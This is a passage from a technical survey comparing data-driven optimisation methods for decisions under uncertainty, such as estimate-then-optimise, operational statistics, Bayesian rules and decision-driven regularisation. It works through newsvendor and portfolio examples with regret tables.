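A positive D favours IEO. Below κ(IEO), D is zero because every decision the family can express has at least that much regret. For t between κ(IEO) and κ(ETO), D approaches 1 as the sample grows, since ETO's regret ends up above the threshold and IEO's below it. The theorem gives a lower bound on D of

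1 − exp(−n(κ(ETO) − t)²/(2s²)) − error terms,

where s is the constant in the s/√n spread of ETO's regret, here 0.12. Above κ(ETO), the theorem guarantees only that IEO is not much worse than ETO, up to errors that vanish as n grows.

A second theorem shows that if ETO has the smaller 1/n part and some further conditions hold, ETO is less likely than IEO to reach a threshold t that is far enough above κ(IEO), again up to error terms. The range of such thresholds starts at κ(IEO) plus a multiple of δ, so when δ is zero it covers every threshold above κ(IEO). In the uniform example it starts at about 0.056, only slightly above ETO's limit of 0.047.

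Exact or nearly exact probabilities for the uniform example show both effects.

| Observations | Regret threshold | Chance that ETO exceeds it | Chance that IEO exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.02 | 76% | 58% |
| 7 | 0.20 | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| 101 | 0.02 | 99.6% | 4% |
| 101 | 0.20 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

With seven observations, IEO has lower average regret than ETO and is more likely to come close to the best order, but it is about three times as likely to lose 40 per cent of the best possible profit. A newsvendor who fears a very bad order might still prefer ETO just past the crossover. With 101 observations, neither method places an order that bad, so this reason for preferring ETO no longer applies.

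Elmachtoub and colleagues conclude that any advantage of ETO under a wrong model is relatively minor and arises only under fairly restrictive conditions. That is reasonable for large samples, where δ dominates. The theorems do not establish it for a handful of observations, because their error terms can be larger than the differences between the methods. The calculations above show that ETO's advantage can be substantial in such small samples. With three observations and an exponential model of uniform demand, IEO's regret is a third higher than ETO's.

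### Model error that shrinks with the sample

Large-sample theory with a fixed model error is less useful to someone with few data, because sampling error vanishes as n grows and the theory then describes a situation in which only model error matters. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by letting the model error shrink as the sample grows, so both errors can remain in the comparison. Statisticians call this local misspecification.

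Let p be the density of one member of the family. The true density is approximately

q(z) = p(z) × [1 + t·u(z)], where t = n^(−α).

The function u gives the direction of the error. It is positive for demand values that are more common than p implies, negative for those that are less common, and zero on average under p. The number t gives the size of the error, and α determines how fast it shrinks.

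Sampling error in a decision is of order n^(−1/2), and the bias from the wrong model is of order n^(−α). Regret depends on their squares, 1/n and n^(−2α), so which method is better depends on whether α is above or below one half. Lan and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the table, each ranking starts with the best method.

| Regime | Decision bias | Decision variance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
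| Mild, α > ½ | Negligible for all | ETO, IEO, SAA | ETO, IEO, SAA |
| Balanced, α = ½ | SAA, IEO, ETO | ETO, IEO, SAA | Depends on the problem |
| Severe, 0 < α < ½ | SAA, IEO, ETO | Negligible for all | SAA, IEO, ETO |

Ties are again possible. A sentence after the theorem on severe misspecification ranks ETO ahead of IEO, but the theorem and its proof give the order shown here. The ranking in the mild regime is the same as for a correct model, and the ranking in the severe regime is the same as for a wrong one.

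The balanced regime is the new case. For a single decision, the average of the limiting distribution of n times the regret is

½ × curvature × (variance constant + b²),

where b is √n times the decision bias. SAA has no bias but the largest variance, while ETO has the smallest variance but the largest bias. IEO is between them on both, so it can have the lowest total, though nothing guarantees that it will.

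### Which errors in the model matter

Lan and colleagues also derive a formula for the bias. It uses the influence function of each method, which describes how the method's decision responds to a slight change in the distribution of the data. If we move a small probability t to the value z, the decision changes by about t × IF(z). In the balanced regime, the bias constant b is

b = E[u(z) × (IF of the method − IF of SAA)],

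with the expectation taken under p. SAA's influence function appears because it also describes how the true best decision moves. The bias is therefore the amount by which a method's decision moves minus the amount by which it should move.

For the newsvendor with an exponential model and a mean of 1, SAA's influence function is +1 for demands above the median (ln 2) and −1 for demands below it. ETO's is 0.693(z − 1), which grows steadily with the demand z, so ETO is too sensitive to very large demands.

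Suppose demand is exponential except that on 5 per cent of days a festival brings demand of about 5. The best order rises from 0.693 to 0.747, but ETO's order rises to 0.832 on average, a bias of 0.085, because the festival days raise the mean much more than the median. Large-sample formulas that account for the added variance of demand imply that ETO has the lower regret up to about 60 observations. If festivals fall on 10 per cent of days, the bias is 0.16 and ETO has the lower regret only up to about 17 observations.

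With a different error in place of the festival, demand on 10 per cent of days is the sum of two independent exponential amounts, as if a second group of customers had arrived. The overall distribution is again not exponential, but ETO's order now averages 0.762 and the best order is 0.767. The regret from bias is therefore about 0.00001, and ETO keeps its lead for tens of thousands of observations.

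The second error does so little harm because its direction, u(z) = z − 1, is also the score of the exponential model at θ = 1, meaning the rate at which the log-density changes with θ. To a first approximation, the error changes the distribution as a small increase in θ would, so the model can match the change by adjusting θ. Lan and colleagues prove more generally that if u is a weighted sum of the model's scores, all three methods have zero bias at the leading order, whatever the cost function. Their example multiplies a normal density by 1 + tz wherever that factor is positive. The result is never normal, but fitting a normal model to it leads to almost the right decisions.

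Errors in other directions are also harmless if the formula for b gives zero, which depends on the decision. A normal model of uniform demand does no harm at the newsvendor's usual prices, where the best order is the median. At a higher selling price, the best order would be a higher quantile, which the same model would generally get wrong.

The influence functions also explain the trade-off between bias and variance. Lan and colleagues show that the influence functions of IEO and ETO are projections of SAA's. In the exponential example, ETO's influence function, 0.693(z − 1), is the best straight-line approximation to SAA's jump from −1 to +1. ETO responds only to the part of the data that a change in θ could explain. Ignoring the rest lowers the variance if it is noise, from 1/n to 0.48/n here, but causes bias if it reflects a real departure from the model.

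### The experiment across the three regimes

Lan and colleagues tested their theory on a newsvendor problem with several products, in which each unsold unit costs 5 and each unit of unmet demand costs 1. The model has the same form as the correct one in the five-product problem. They took the version with θ = 3 and distorted it in one of two directions, using α = 2 for mild misspecification, 0.5 for balanced and 0.1 for severe. With 100 observations, t is then 0.0001, 0.1 and 0.63.

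In both directions, ETO had the lowest regret and SAA the highest when misspecification was mild, and the order reversed when it was severe. IEO did best in the balanced case. This supports the idea that IEO can be a useful compromise, but two directions in one family of problems are too few to show how often it is one.

The simulated demand must also have differed from the stated formula for the distorted distributions, perhaps because extreme values were cut off. The formula multiplies the normal density by exp(t·u(z)), where u is found by multiplying together the squared demands or the squared deviations from the mean. With two or more products, this factor grows faster than the normal density falls, so the total probability would be infinite. With only one product, IEO and SAA would coincide. The rankings agree with the theory, but the experiment is weak evidence about how much the methods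 differ at a particular sample size.

### Why α cannot be read off a data set

Local misspecification lets the model error shrink as the sample grows, which is a mathematical device for studying cases where model error and sampling error are of similar size. Lan and colleagues warn against taking it literally. Collecting more data on newspaper demand does not bring the true demand distribution closer to an exponential one.

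A single data set has one size and comes from one distribution, so it has no value of α. If t is 0.1 and n is 100, then t equals n^(−1/2), which would suggest balanced misspecification, but it also equals 0.32 × n^(−1/4), which would suggest severe misspecification, and 10 × n^(−1), which would suggest mild. Only a rule for how t changes with n could distinguish them, and in practice there is no such rule. If the model error is fixed, as with festivals on 5 per cent of days, the same newsvendor goes through all three cases as she collects more records. Sampling error dominates after ten days, the two errors are similar after about 60, and model error dominates after a thousand.

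She could instead try to estimate the bias by comparing ETO's order with the sample median. In the exponential example, the variance of the difference between the two orders is about (1 − 0.48)/n = 0.52/n when the model error is small. The two methods have equal regret when the squared bias is also 0.52/n. At the crossover, the bias is therefore as large as the standard error of her estimate, and a conventional test at the 5 per cent level would detect it only about 17 per cent of the time. The better method is hardest to identify from the data when the average regrets are close, though the wrong choice then adds little regret on average.

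## Decision rules designed for the sample size in hand

If past demands average 9, ETO with an exponential model orders 6.24 newspapers, whether the average comes from three days of records or three hundred. IEO and SAA also don't account for the amount of data, since copying every observation ten times would not change the average costs they minimise. A finite-sample decision rule can order a different number with three days of records than with three hundred, because it minimises expected cost over samples of the size in hand.

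### A better multiple of the sample mean

Liyanage and Shanthikumar use the term "operational statistic" for a rule that turns data directly into a decision. In *A practical inventory control policy using operational statistics*, they keep the sample mean X̄ from ETO but choose a new multiplier for it.

Let the price be p and the cost c, and suppose the newsvendor orders zX̄ for some number z. If demand is exponential with mean θ, an order of w sells θ(1 − e^(−w/θ)) papers on average. Averaging over samples, with the same gamma formula that gave the regret of ETO, we get

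expected profit = θ × [p(1 − (1 + z/n)^(−n)) − cz].

The unknown θ only multiplies the whole expression, so the best z is the same for every θ and the newsvendor can compute it without knowing mean demand. Setting the derivative to zero gives p(1 + z/n)^(−(n+1)) = c, and therefore

z = n((p/c)^(1/(n+1)) − 1).

ETO uses z = ln(p/c) for every n, which is the limit of this formula as n grows. At the usual prices, z = 0.693. The table assumes θ = 1, for which the best possible profit is 0.307.

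| Observations | Best multiple z | Regret of ETO | Regret with the best multiple | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.181 | 0.135 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.520 | 0.103 | 0.087 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.612 | 0.045 | 0.042 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.671 | 0.0118 | 0.0116 | 2% |

With demands of 3, 8 and 16, the newsvendor would order 5.11 papers instead of 6.24.

The improvement is in average regret only. With five observations, the chance of losing more than 0.1 falls slightly, from 12.7 to 11.7 per cent, but ETO is a little more likely to choose an order very close to the best one.

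### Why the correction can go either way

The correction for scarce data can raise the order, although the table may suggest that it always lowers it. For example, at a price of 20 and a cost of 1, with two observations, the best multiple is 3.43 and ETO's is 3.00.

Raising z adds the most papers in samples where X̄ happens to be high. The order is already too large in those samples, so the extra papers are less likely to sell, which favours a smaller multiple. But as the order grows, the chance of selling one more paper falls steeply at first and then levels off, so its average over high and low orders is greater than its value at the average order. This favours a larger multiple. In large samples, the second effect is stronger when the price is more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the cost. With a single observation, the price has to be more than about 12.3 times the cost.

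The formula also explains an earlier odd result. At a price of 4 with one observation, it gives z = 1, the same order as IEO.

### The best rule of any form

Ordering a multiple of the sample mean is convenient, but another function of the data might earn more profit. Chu, Shanthikumar and Shen showed how to find the best function in *Solving operational statistics via a Bayesian analysis* (2008). Their method applies when demand is θZ, where the scale θ is unknown but the distribution of Z, and hence the shape of the demand distribution, is known.

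The search can leave out many rules from the start. If the newsvendor counts demand in cartons instead of single papers, her order should be the same physical quantity. Multiplying all the data by a number should therefore multiply the order by that number. Feng, Li and Shanthikumar (2026), in *Transfer Learning, Cross Learning and Co-Learning with Operational Data Analytics (ODA)*, set out how to find the best rule with this property. For the newsvendor, the calculation comes to this:

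1. Give each possible θ a weight of 1/θ² times the likelihood of the observed demands.
2. Average the demand distributions for all values of θ, using these weights.
3. Order the usual quantile of the averaged distribution.

One factor of 1/θ gives all scales equal weight, so the range from 1 to 10 counts as much as the range from 10 to 100. The other expresses profit relative to mean demand; without it, the largest values of θ would dominate. The weights are a device for finding the rule, and the newsvendor does not have to believe that they describe the world.

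When demand is exponential, the next demand exceeds w with probability (1 + w/(nX̄))^(−(n+1)) under the averaged distribution. Setting this probability equal to c/p gives the formula for z above, so for exponential demand no rule with the scaling property does better than the best multiple of the mean.

The gain can be larger for other demand distributions. Suppose demand is equally likely to take any value from 0 to θ, and let M be the largest of n observed demands. At the usual prices, the ETO order is M/2, but the multiple of M that minimises expected regret is (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)). This is always more than a half, so the correction raises the order, whereas at the same prices it lowers the order for exponential demand. With θ = 1 and five observations, the correction reduces expected regret from 0.0119 to 0.0069.

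Lu, Shanthikumar and Shen (2015) show in *Technical note* that these rules beat separate estimation and optimisation and still approach the best order as data accumulate. They find the benefit is larger when demand is more variable. They also extend the rules to a newsvendor who wants to limit her losses in bad outcomes, counting both an unlucky sample and unlucky demand as sources of risk.

### From one formula to a general framework

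Feng and Shanthikumar (2023), in *The framework of parametric and nonparametric operational data analytics*, generalise this idea into a method. The analyst chooses a class of functions from data to decisions, and then a way to estimate how well each function would perform. For problems with the scaling property, they prove that no rule of any form beats the best scaling rule at every value of θ.

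Two later papers apply the recipe to harder versions of the newsvendor problem. In *Solving the Price-Setting Newsvendor Problem with Parametric Operational Data Analytics (ODA)*, Chu, Feng and colleagues (2025) let the newsvendor set her price as well as her order, without knowing how demand depends on price. She evaluates the order rules to estimate the profit available at each price, then chooses the price with the highest estimate. They report that this gives a higher average profit, a better worst case and better results on the standard deviation of profit than estimating first and then optimising, even when the sample is very small relative to the variability of demand.

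The other paper, *Contextual Data-Integrated Newsvendor Solution with Operational Data Analytics (ODA)* by Feng, Shanthikumar and Wu (2025), lets demand depend on features. It replaces the scaling property with a broader one called equivariance, which requires the order to change correspondingly when the data change in certain ways. At any sample size, no other rule does better than the best equivariant rule in every case. The paper also finds that rules without this property can perform erratically on small samples.

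### Borrowing the shape of demand from other records

A firm seldom knows the shape of its demand distribution, but it may have longer records from a similar product or place. Feng and colleagues studied one product in 60 distribution centres of JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, over 31 days. Mean demand differed widely between centres, but the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean was almost the same. After they divided each centre's demand by its mean, statistical tests suggested that the distributions were the same. With only 31 days per centre, such tests could miss moderate differences in shape.

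If the shapes do match, a new centre with five days of records can use an old centre's data in two ways. Transfer learning computes a good order for the old centre and rescales it by the ratio of the two centres' average demands. Cross-learning uses the old records to simulate many five-day samples, tests different multiples of the sample mean as order quantities on them, and keeps the multiple with the highest average profit. Unlike transfer learning, it therefore accounts for the unreliability of the new centre's average.

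Feng and colleagues compared them in 100,000 simulations at a price of 10 and a cost of 3. Demand followed a gamma distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation 3.16 times the mean, and the old centre had 1,000 observations. The ETO row follows from this distribution and was not part of their experiment.

| Method | Profit with 5 observations | Profit with 10 observations |
|---|---|---|
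| SAA on the new centre's data | −0.598 | −0.217 |
| SAA transferred from the old centre | 0.033 | 0.087 |
| ETO with the shape known | 0.034 | 0.089 |
| Cross-learning, multiple of the mean | 0.074 | 0.103 |
| Best rule with the shape known | 0.076 | 0.105 |

Transfer learning performs much like ETO because, as Feng and colleagues prove, it becomes ETO with a known shape when there are many old records. ETO orders 0.174 times the sample mean, while the best multiple for five observations is 0.081. Using this smaller multiple cuts the order by more than half and more than doubles the profit. A newsvendor who knew the true mean would earn still more, about 0.165.

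This gain is far bigger than in the exponential example. Demand here is extremely variable, with almost none on most days and a great deal on a few, so five days of data provide very little information about the mean.

Feng and colleagues also consider many centres, each with a short record. Their co-learning method sets aside one observation from each centre in turn, applies a candidate rule to the rest, and picks the rule with the highest average profit across all centres. With five observations per centre, the average profit was 0.057 for 20 centres and 0.075 for 500, close to the 0.076 of the best rule with a known shape. SAA on each centre's own data lost about 0.61.

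### Averaging over a prior

The scaling argument works because one multiple is best for every θ. In most problems the best rule depends on the unknown parameters, so the analyst has to say which values matter most. *A Pareto Dominance Principle for Data-Driven Optimization* (2020) avoids this difficulty by using a criterion based on the probability that a decision's true cost exceeds its estimated cost.

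Loke and colleagues keep the original criterion and average it over possible parameter values. They first called the method Optimize-via-Predict and later Optimize-via-Estimate. The analyst chooses a family of distributions and a prior u(θ), then looks for the rule d that minimises

∫ u(θ) × [expected cost of d over samples of size n, if θ is true] dθ.

This looks like a search over all functions of the data, but it splits into small problems. The expression is an average over parameter values and over data sets, and we can take the two averages in either order. If we fix the data set first, the rule has only to name one decision for it, and the best one minimises

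∫ u(θ) × L(data; θ) × v(w; θ) dθ,

where L is the likelihood of the data and v(w; θ) is the expected cost of decision w when θ is true. The prior times the likelihood is proportional to the posterior, the updated weights on θ after seeing the data. The best rule therefore minimises posterior expected cost, and the analyst needs to solve only for the data set that actually arrived.

The rule uses the data only through the likelihood, so it depends on them only through a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the sample's information about θ. For exponential demand, this statistic consists of the number of observations and their sum.

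The result is standard in Bayesian statistics. Davarnia, Kocuk and Cornuéjols (2020), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Solution Estimators in Stochastic Optimization*, prove a version of it and compare the optimal rule with a shortcut that plugs the posterior mean of θ into the optimiser. When the cost is linear in the uncertain quantity and θ is that quantity's mean, the shortcut gives the same decision, as with the shrunken project values described earlier. For other costs, Davarnia and colleagues construct cases in which the difference is arbitrarily large. The optimal rule took less computing time than the shortcut in their portfolio problem, but in a second application it took a lot of computing time and its solutions were unstable.

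We can easily compute how much the prior helps or hurts the newsvendor. Suppose demand is exponential with a true mean of 10 and she has three days of records. A convenient kind of prior works like additional imaginary days of records. If the prior is worth three days averaging 10, she adds 30 to her total demand, counts six days instead of three, and applies the formula for z.

| Rule | Average regret (best profit 3.07) |
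|---|---|
| ETO | 0.72 |
| Best multiple of the sample mean | 0.64 |
| Prior worth three days averaging 10 | 0.19 |
| Prior worth three days averaging 30 | 1.38 |

A good prior reduces regret far more than the scaling correction does, because it has the same effect as more data. A prior that is wrong by a factor of three nearly doubles the regret of ETO.

The Berkeley thesis *Topics in Modeling Uncertainty with Learning* proposes generalised operational statistics, an intermediate approach that uses prior information but guarantees an improvement over the classical solution across a whole set of parameter values. The thesis applies the approach to portfolios with uncertain mean returns. It also reports that traditional robust solutions fitted to a few data points can do worse than plugging in an estimate.

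### A portfolio test with dependent data

The methods so far assume independent observations. Wang and colleagues extend Optimize-via-Estimate to time series, in which each period's value depends on earlier ones. They test it on the problem of a fund manager who chooses how much of each asset to hold. The manager wants high returns, low risk and low trading costs. The manager knows the expected returns but not next period's trading volume, and trades cost more when volume is low.

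Log volume follows a vector autoregressive moving-average (VARMA) process, in which each value depends on recent values and recent shocks for all the assets. The method averages the trading-cost term over parameter values drawn from the prior, weighted by the likelihood of the observed series, which gives a simple formula for the best portfolio. It is compared with ETO, which fits the same VARMA model by maximum likelihood, and with four machine-learning forecasters in predict-then-optimise form. The two tree-based forecasters are also converted into ETO methods by using many weighted predictions instead of one.

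The next table shows regret when the VARMA model is correct, as a percentage of the cost achieved by someone who knows the true parameters.

| Method | 2 assets | 5 assets | 10 assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimize-via-Estimate | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| ETO with a VARMA model | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Random forest, many predictions | 14.66 | 14.58 | 5.33 |
| Random forest, single prediction | 47.53 | 34.62 | 17.15 |
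| Recurrent network (LSTM), single prediction | 15.02 | 18.23 | 10.55 |

The useful comparison is between the first two rows. The gap between them widens with ten assets, where fitting the VARMA model by maximum likelihood becomes unstable. However, both regrets are well below 1 per cent. Wang and colleagues also drew the true parameters from a prior, which suits a method that averages over a prior.

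The comparison is somewhat unfair to the machine-learning methods. They forecast from up to ten recent periods, but the formula that scores each portfolio uses the long-run distribution of volume, not its distribution given what happened recently. If a method correctly predicts an unusually quiet fortnight and trades less, the score counts this as an error. This may partly explain why accurate forecasts accompanied poor decisions in this experiment.

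Wang and colleagues then generated data from VARMA processes with more lags than the model allowed, using five assets because ETO was unstable with ten. Optimize-via-Estimate still had the lowest regret in most settings, though ETO's was only slightly higher. The advantage shrank more when the model left out lagged shocks than when it left out lagged values. Wang and colleagues expected their method to be more sensitive than ETO to a wrong model, since it uses the model both to weight the parameter values and to compute costs.

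On real data the advantage disappeared. For four stocks between 2010 and 2019, regret was 0.02 per cent for Optimize-via-Estimate, for ETO and for the random forest with many predictions. The recurrent networks had regret of 0.03 and 0.04 per cent, but one tree-based method with a single prediction reached 328 per cent. Wang and colleagues used stocks whose volume a VARMA model describes well. They created additional data sets by shifting the start date of each two-week period by a few days, so the data sets overlap heavily and contain less information than the same number of independent ones would.

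### The newsvendor without a model

A finite-sample rule can guard against the worst distribution instead of assuming a family of distributions or a prior. Besbes and Mouchtaki (2021) do this for the newsvendor problem in *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?*. For each demand distribution, they divide a rule's expected regret by the lowest possible expected cost, and they judge the rule by the largest such ratio. Cost here is the cost of unsold stock plus that of unmet demand.

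They calculate this worst case exactly for SAA at every sample size. They prove that the worst distribution always has only two possible values of demand, so they need to search over only a single number instead of all distributions. If a unit of unmet demand costs nine times as much as an unsold unit, the best order is the 90th percentile of demand. SAA's worst-case regret is then 26.8 per cent with 20 observations and 8.1 per cent with 100. Earlier theory needed 5,088 observations to guarantee regret of at most 25 per cent, but the exact calculation shows that 21 are enough.

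More data can also make SAA worse. Their result, applied to smaller samples, gives a worst-case regret of about 21 per cent with 15 observations and 29 per cent with 19. SAA orders the second-highest past demand throughout this range, and that value tends to climb further above the 90th percentile as observations accumulate. At 20 observations, SAA switches to the third-highest.

The rule with the smallest worst-case regret removes these jumps by choosing the order quantity at random from two neighbouring past demands, with probabilities that depend on n. Ordering a weighted average of the two is at least as good for every distribution.

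| Worst-case regret | Observations needed by SAA | Observations needed by the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21 | 14 |
| 15% | 42 | 25 |
| 10% | 71 | 50 |
| 5% | 210 | 161 |

Besbes and Mouchtaki report that their rule also typically matches or beats SAA on common distributions. However, in simulations by Feng and colleagues with highly variable demand, a rule of this type lost 1.44 with five observations, while SAA lost 0.60. A rule that protects against the worst distribution can perform poorly under a particular one, and a worst-case guarantee relative to the lowest possible cost does not limit losses relative to profit.

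### Why large samples favour no correction

These rules beat ETO even when the model is correct. This is consistent with the theorem that ETO has the smallest regret in large samples, because the theorem compares ETO only with IEO and SAA and concerns the limit of n times the regret. In the exponential example, the best multiple lowers regret by about 0.10/n², while regret is about 0.24/n. Multiplied by n, this reduction goes to zero as n grows, so both rules have the same limit. The Cramér–Rao bound for unbiased estimators does not rule out the improvement either, because the corrected order is deliberately biased.

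SAA has a similar property. *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample* (2021) shows that a decision slightly more pessimistic or more optimistic about the distribution can always beat SAA with a finite data set, but that nothing can in the large-sample limit. Besbes and Mouchtaki likewise find that the worst-case regrets of SAA and their best rule both shrink as C/√n, with the same constant C.

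Uniform demand between 0 and θ, which the theorem does not cover, is an exception. The best multiple of the largest observed demand has about half the regret of ETO however large the sample, although both regrets are tiny in large samples.

In smooth problems, the correction is therefore worth making only when data are very scarce or demand is very variable. For the exponential newsvendor, the gain is 5 per cent of the best possible profit with two observations, 1 per cent with five and less than 0.1 per cent with twenty.

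A wrong model can easily raise regret by more than that. Suppose demand is really uniform between 0 and 2, and the newsvendor applies the exponential correction. ETO's order is already too low on average, and the correction lowers it further. With three observations, her expected regret rises from 0.074 to 0.111, above SAA's 0.100. The corrected rule does worse than ETO here at every sample size, because it uses the exponential model to set both the best order for a given mean and the size and direction of the adjustment.

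## Combining prediction accuracy with decision cost

Many models can have the same decision cost, so decision cost alone may not distinguish between them, while least squares ignores the decision. Some methods combine the two, either by adding a decision term to a prediction loss or by using decision cost to adjust a forecast within limits. Others add a penalty or outside information to sample average approximation (SAA). All of these methods introduce some bias with the aim of reducing variance by more.

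### Decision-driven regularisation

In *Decision-Driven Regularization*, Loke, Tang, Xiao and Zhang keep the prediction loss and add a decision term to it. When the cost is linear in the unknown quantities, their method chooses the model parameters θ that minimise

L(θ) − λ × (1/n) Σ min over w of [μ zᵢ·w + (1 − μ) ẑᵢ·w].

L is a prediction loss such as mean squared error, zᵢ is the list of observed costs in record i, and ẑᵢ is the model's forecast of them. The bracket is the cost of decision w under a blend of observed and forecast costs. The number μ sets the blend, and λ sets the weight of the whole term.

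The minus sign biases the method towards models that predict a high cost even for the best decision. This counteracts optimism, since an optimiser tends to pick options whose forecast costs are too low.

Suppose the side road in the earlier motorway example takes 6x minutes instead of x². The courier should still switch to the motorway, which takes 36 minutes, when the traffic index x exceeds 6. The analyst correctly assumes that the side road's time is proportional to x, but the least-squares slope is equally likely to be 20 per cent too low or 20 per cent too high. The table shows the results for μ = 0 if the recorded values of x are evenly spread.

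| Fit | Estimated slope | Switches at x = | Mean squared error of slope | Average regret (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 4.80 or 7.20 | 7.50 or 5.00 | 1.44 | 0.41 |
| λ = 10 | 5.02 or 7.31 | 7.17 or 4.93 | 1.33 | 0.31 |
| λ = 300 | 7.67 or 9.20 | 4.69 or 3.91 | 6.50 | 0.76 |

With λ = 10, the average slope rises from 6 to 6.16, which introduces bias, but the two possible slopes move closer together. They move closer because a slope that is too low makes the side road look best on more days, so the decision term raises it more than it raises a slope that is too high. With λ = 300, the bias outweighs the benefit of the closer slopes, and regret is nearly twice that of least squares.

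The decision term can also make decisions worse. In the original example, where the side road takes x² minutes, the least-squares line makes the courier switch at 5 instead of 6. Setting λ to 10 moves the switch to 4.77 and raises average regret from 0.47 to 0.70 minutes, because the line already overestimates the side road's time near the switching point and the decision term raises that forecast further. The term therefore helps when forecasts make an option look too good, but it does not correct every misspecified model.

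Loke, Tang and colleagues start by choosing the decision with the lowest forecast cost among those whose forecast and observed costs differ by no more than a set amount. Moving this constraint into the objective produces the blend, in which μ weights the difference between the two costs. At μ = 1 the blend no longer depends on the model, so the model is fitted on prediction loss alone.

They also prove that the method is equivalent to a form of robust optimisation when 0 ≤ μ < 1, under convexity conditions that linear models with squared error satisfy. The robust problem uses the set of models whose prediction loss is within ρ of the lowest possible. Its solution is the decisions for the past records that minimise the blended cost under the least favourable model in this set. Decision-driven regularisation returns that model. A larger λ corresponds to a larger ρ, and so to more caution. If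 L is minus twice the log-likelihood, the set contains the models under which the data are at most e^(ρ/2) times less probable than under the best-fitting one. The resulting guarantee covers the blended cost, which is only a substitute for the true cost.

A second derivation bounds the worst regret over a set of plausible outcomes, up to a constant. It requires a prediction loss that satisfies the triangle inequality, so it applies to absolute error but not squared error.

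SPO+, the convex substitute for decision cost, is the special case with μ = −1, λ = 1 and L equal to twice the forecast cost of the decision that was best in hindsight. Because this L does not measure forecast error, SPO+ lacks the component that keeps forecasts close to the data.

### Tests of decision-driven regularisation

Loke, Tang and colleagues compared their method with least squares and SPO+ on simulated problems on a 3 by 3 grid. They used 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 observations, and separately varied the number of features, the noise and the degree of misspecification. They set μ to 0.75 and λ to 0.8 throughout.

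Their method had lower regret than least squares in every setting, by between 0 and 70 per cent according to their charts. It also won the head-to-head comparison at every sample size except 1,000, where least squares is already accurate. This is the pattern to expect if the decision term mainly offsets sampling error.

The charts show regret more than 80 per cent lower than that of SPO+ in every setting. If both percentages measure the same thing, SPO+ must have had at least 1.5 times the regret of least squares throughout, even when the model was badly misspecified. Elmachtoub and Grigas found that SPO+ had the lower regret in that case. The margin over SPO+ may therefore depend on details of the simulation or of how SPO+ was trained, so the comparison with least squares is more informative.

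The method was about as accurate as least squares on new data, with a root-mean-square error of 4.183 compared with 4.185, although its training error was slightly higher. The similarity is plausible because the decision term's effect on the forecasts is proportional to λ(1 − μ), which is only 0.2 here. A random forest had a much lower training error, 1.65, but an error of 4.43 on new data. XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, had a training error of 3.11 and an error of 4.58 on new data. Limiting tree depth did not bring either method's error on new data down to that of least squares.

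### Why ridge and lasso can improve forecasts and worsen decisions

Ridge regression penalises the squares of a model's coefficients, and lasso penalises their absolute values. Both shrink the coefficients towards zero, which often makes forecasts more accurate when data are scarce. Neither penalty depends on which decisions are available.

In the example where the road takes 6x minutes, the ridge penalty that gives the most accurate forecasts divides each estimated slope by 1.04. Mean squared forecast error falls by 4 per cent, but the courier now switches at 7.8 or 5.2, and average regret rises from 0.41 to 0.49 minutes. The switching point is 36 divided by the slope, so a slope that is too low causes more regret than one that is too high by the same amount. Ridge lowers both estimates, which moves the one that was already too low further from the true slope.

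Loke, Tang and colleagues saw a similar effect in simulations. Ridge and lasso both forecast better than least squares but led to significantly worse decisions. To explain this, they compared the direction in which each penalty pulls the least-squares coefficients with the direction in which the decision term pulls them. Over 100 simulations, the mean angle between the two directions was 72 degrees for ridge and 82 degrees for lasso.

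The penalties are nearly unrelated to the decision term, since these angles are close to the 90 degrees that separate unrelated directions. At 72 degrees, about 31 per cent of each step still goes in the decision-driven direction, and at 82 degrees about 14 per cent does. The effect of the rest of the step depends on the problem, so the angles alone do not show that ridge and lasso make decisions worse. Shrinkage can improve decisions, as it did for the noisy project estimates earlier.

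### Adjusting an accurate forecast within limits

A different way to restrain decision-focused training is to start from a forecaster that already predicts well and allow only small changes. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DFF*, call this decision-focused fine-tuning. It works in three steps:

1. Train any forecaster for accuracy, or take an existing one, and leave it fixed.
2. Multiply each forecast by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which a small neural network computes from the features.
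3. Train that network on decision cost, using SPO+ in their experiments.

The original forecaster doesn't need gradients, so it can be a set of decision trees or a simulation. The limit applies to every forecast, however few data the analyst has, so the root-mean-square error can rise by at most ε times the root-mean-square size of the original forecasts. If the original forecasts are 20 and 22 minutes and ε is 0.2, the error can rise by at most 4.2 minutes.

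The limit also determines which decisions fine-tuning can change. With ε = 0.2, it can reverse the ranking of two routes only if the longer forecast is less than 1.5 times the shorter. It could reverse forecasts of 20 and 22 minutes, but not 20 and 40. The method therefore keeps the original forecaster's bias when forecasts are far apart and allows the variance of decision-focused training only when they are close. The benchmark tests used ε = 0.5, which raises the ratio to 3 and so restrains fine-tuning only loosely.

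The next table gives regret as a percentage of the cost or value of the best decision in hindsight. The first four rows use simulated data. The last two concern how DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, divides a subsidy budget between cities.

| Task | Original forecaster | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Network flow, first data set | 4.49 | 4.39 |
| Network flow, second data set | 4.88 | 4.81 |
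| Portfolio, first data set | 16.08 | 15.97 |
| Portfolio, second data set | 15.92 | 15.91 |
| DiDi subsidies, XGBoost | 2.54 | 2.39 |
| DiDi subsidies, simulation model | 2.79 | 2.11 |

Fine-tuning on decision cost brings very small gains on simulated data. On the first network-flow data set, training the boosted trees in two halves reduced regret from 5.26 to 4.49, and fine-tuning then reduced it by only another 0.10. Yang and colleagues split the data so that fine-tuning would not learn from the trees' forecasts for records they had already fitted. On the first portfolio data set, an ordinary neural network trained for accuracy had a regret of 14.46, lower than either version of the trees.

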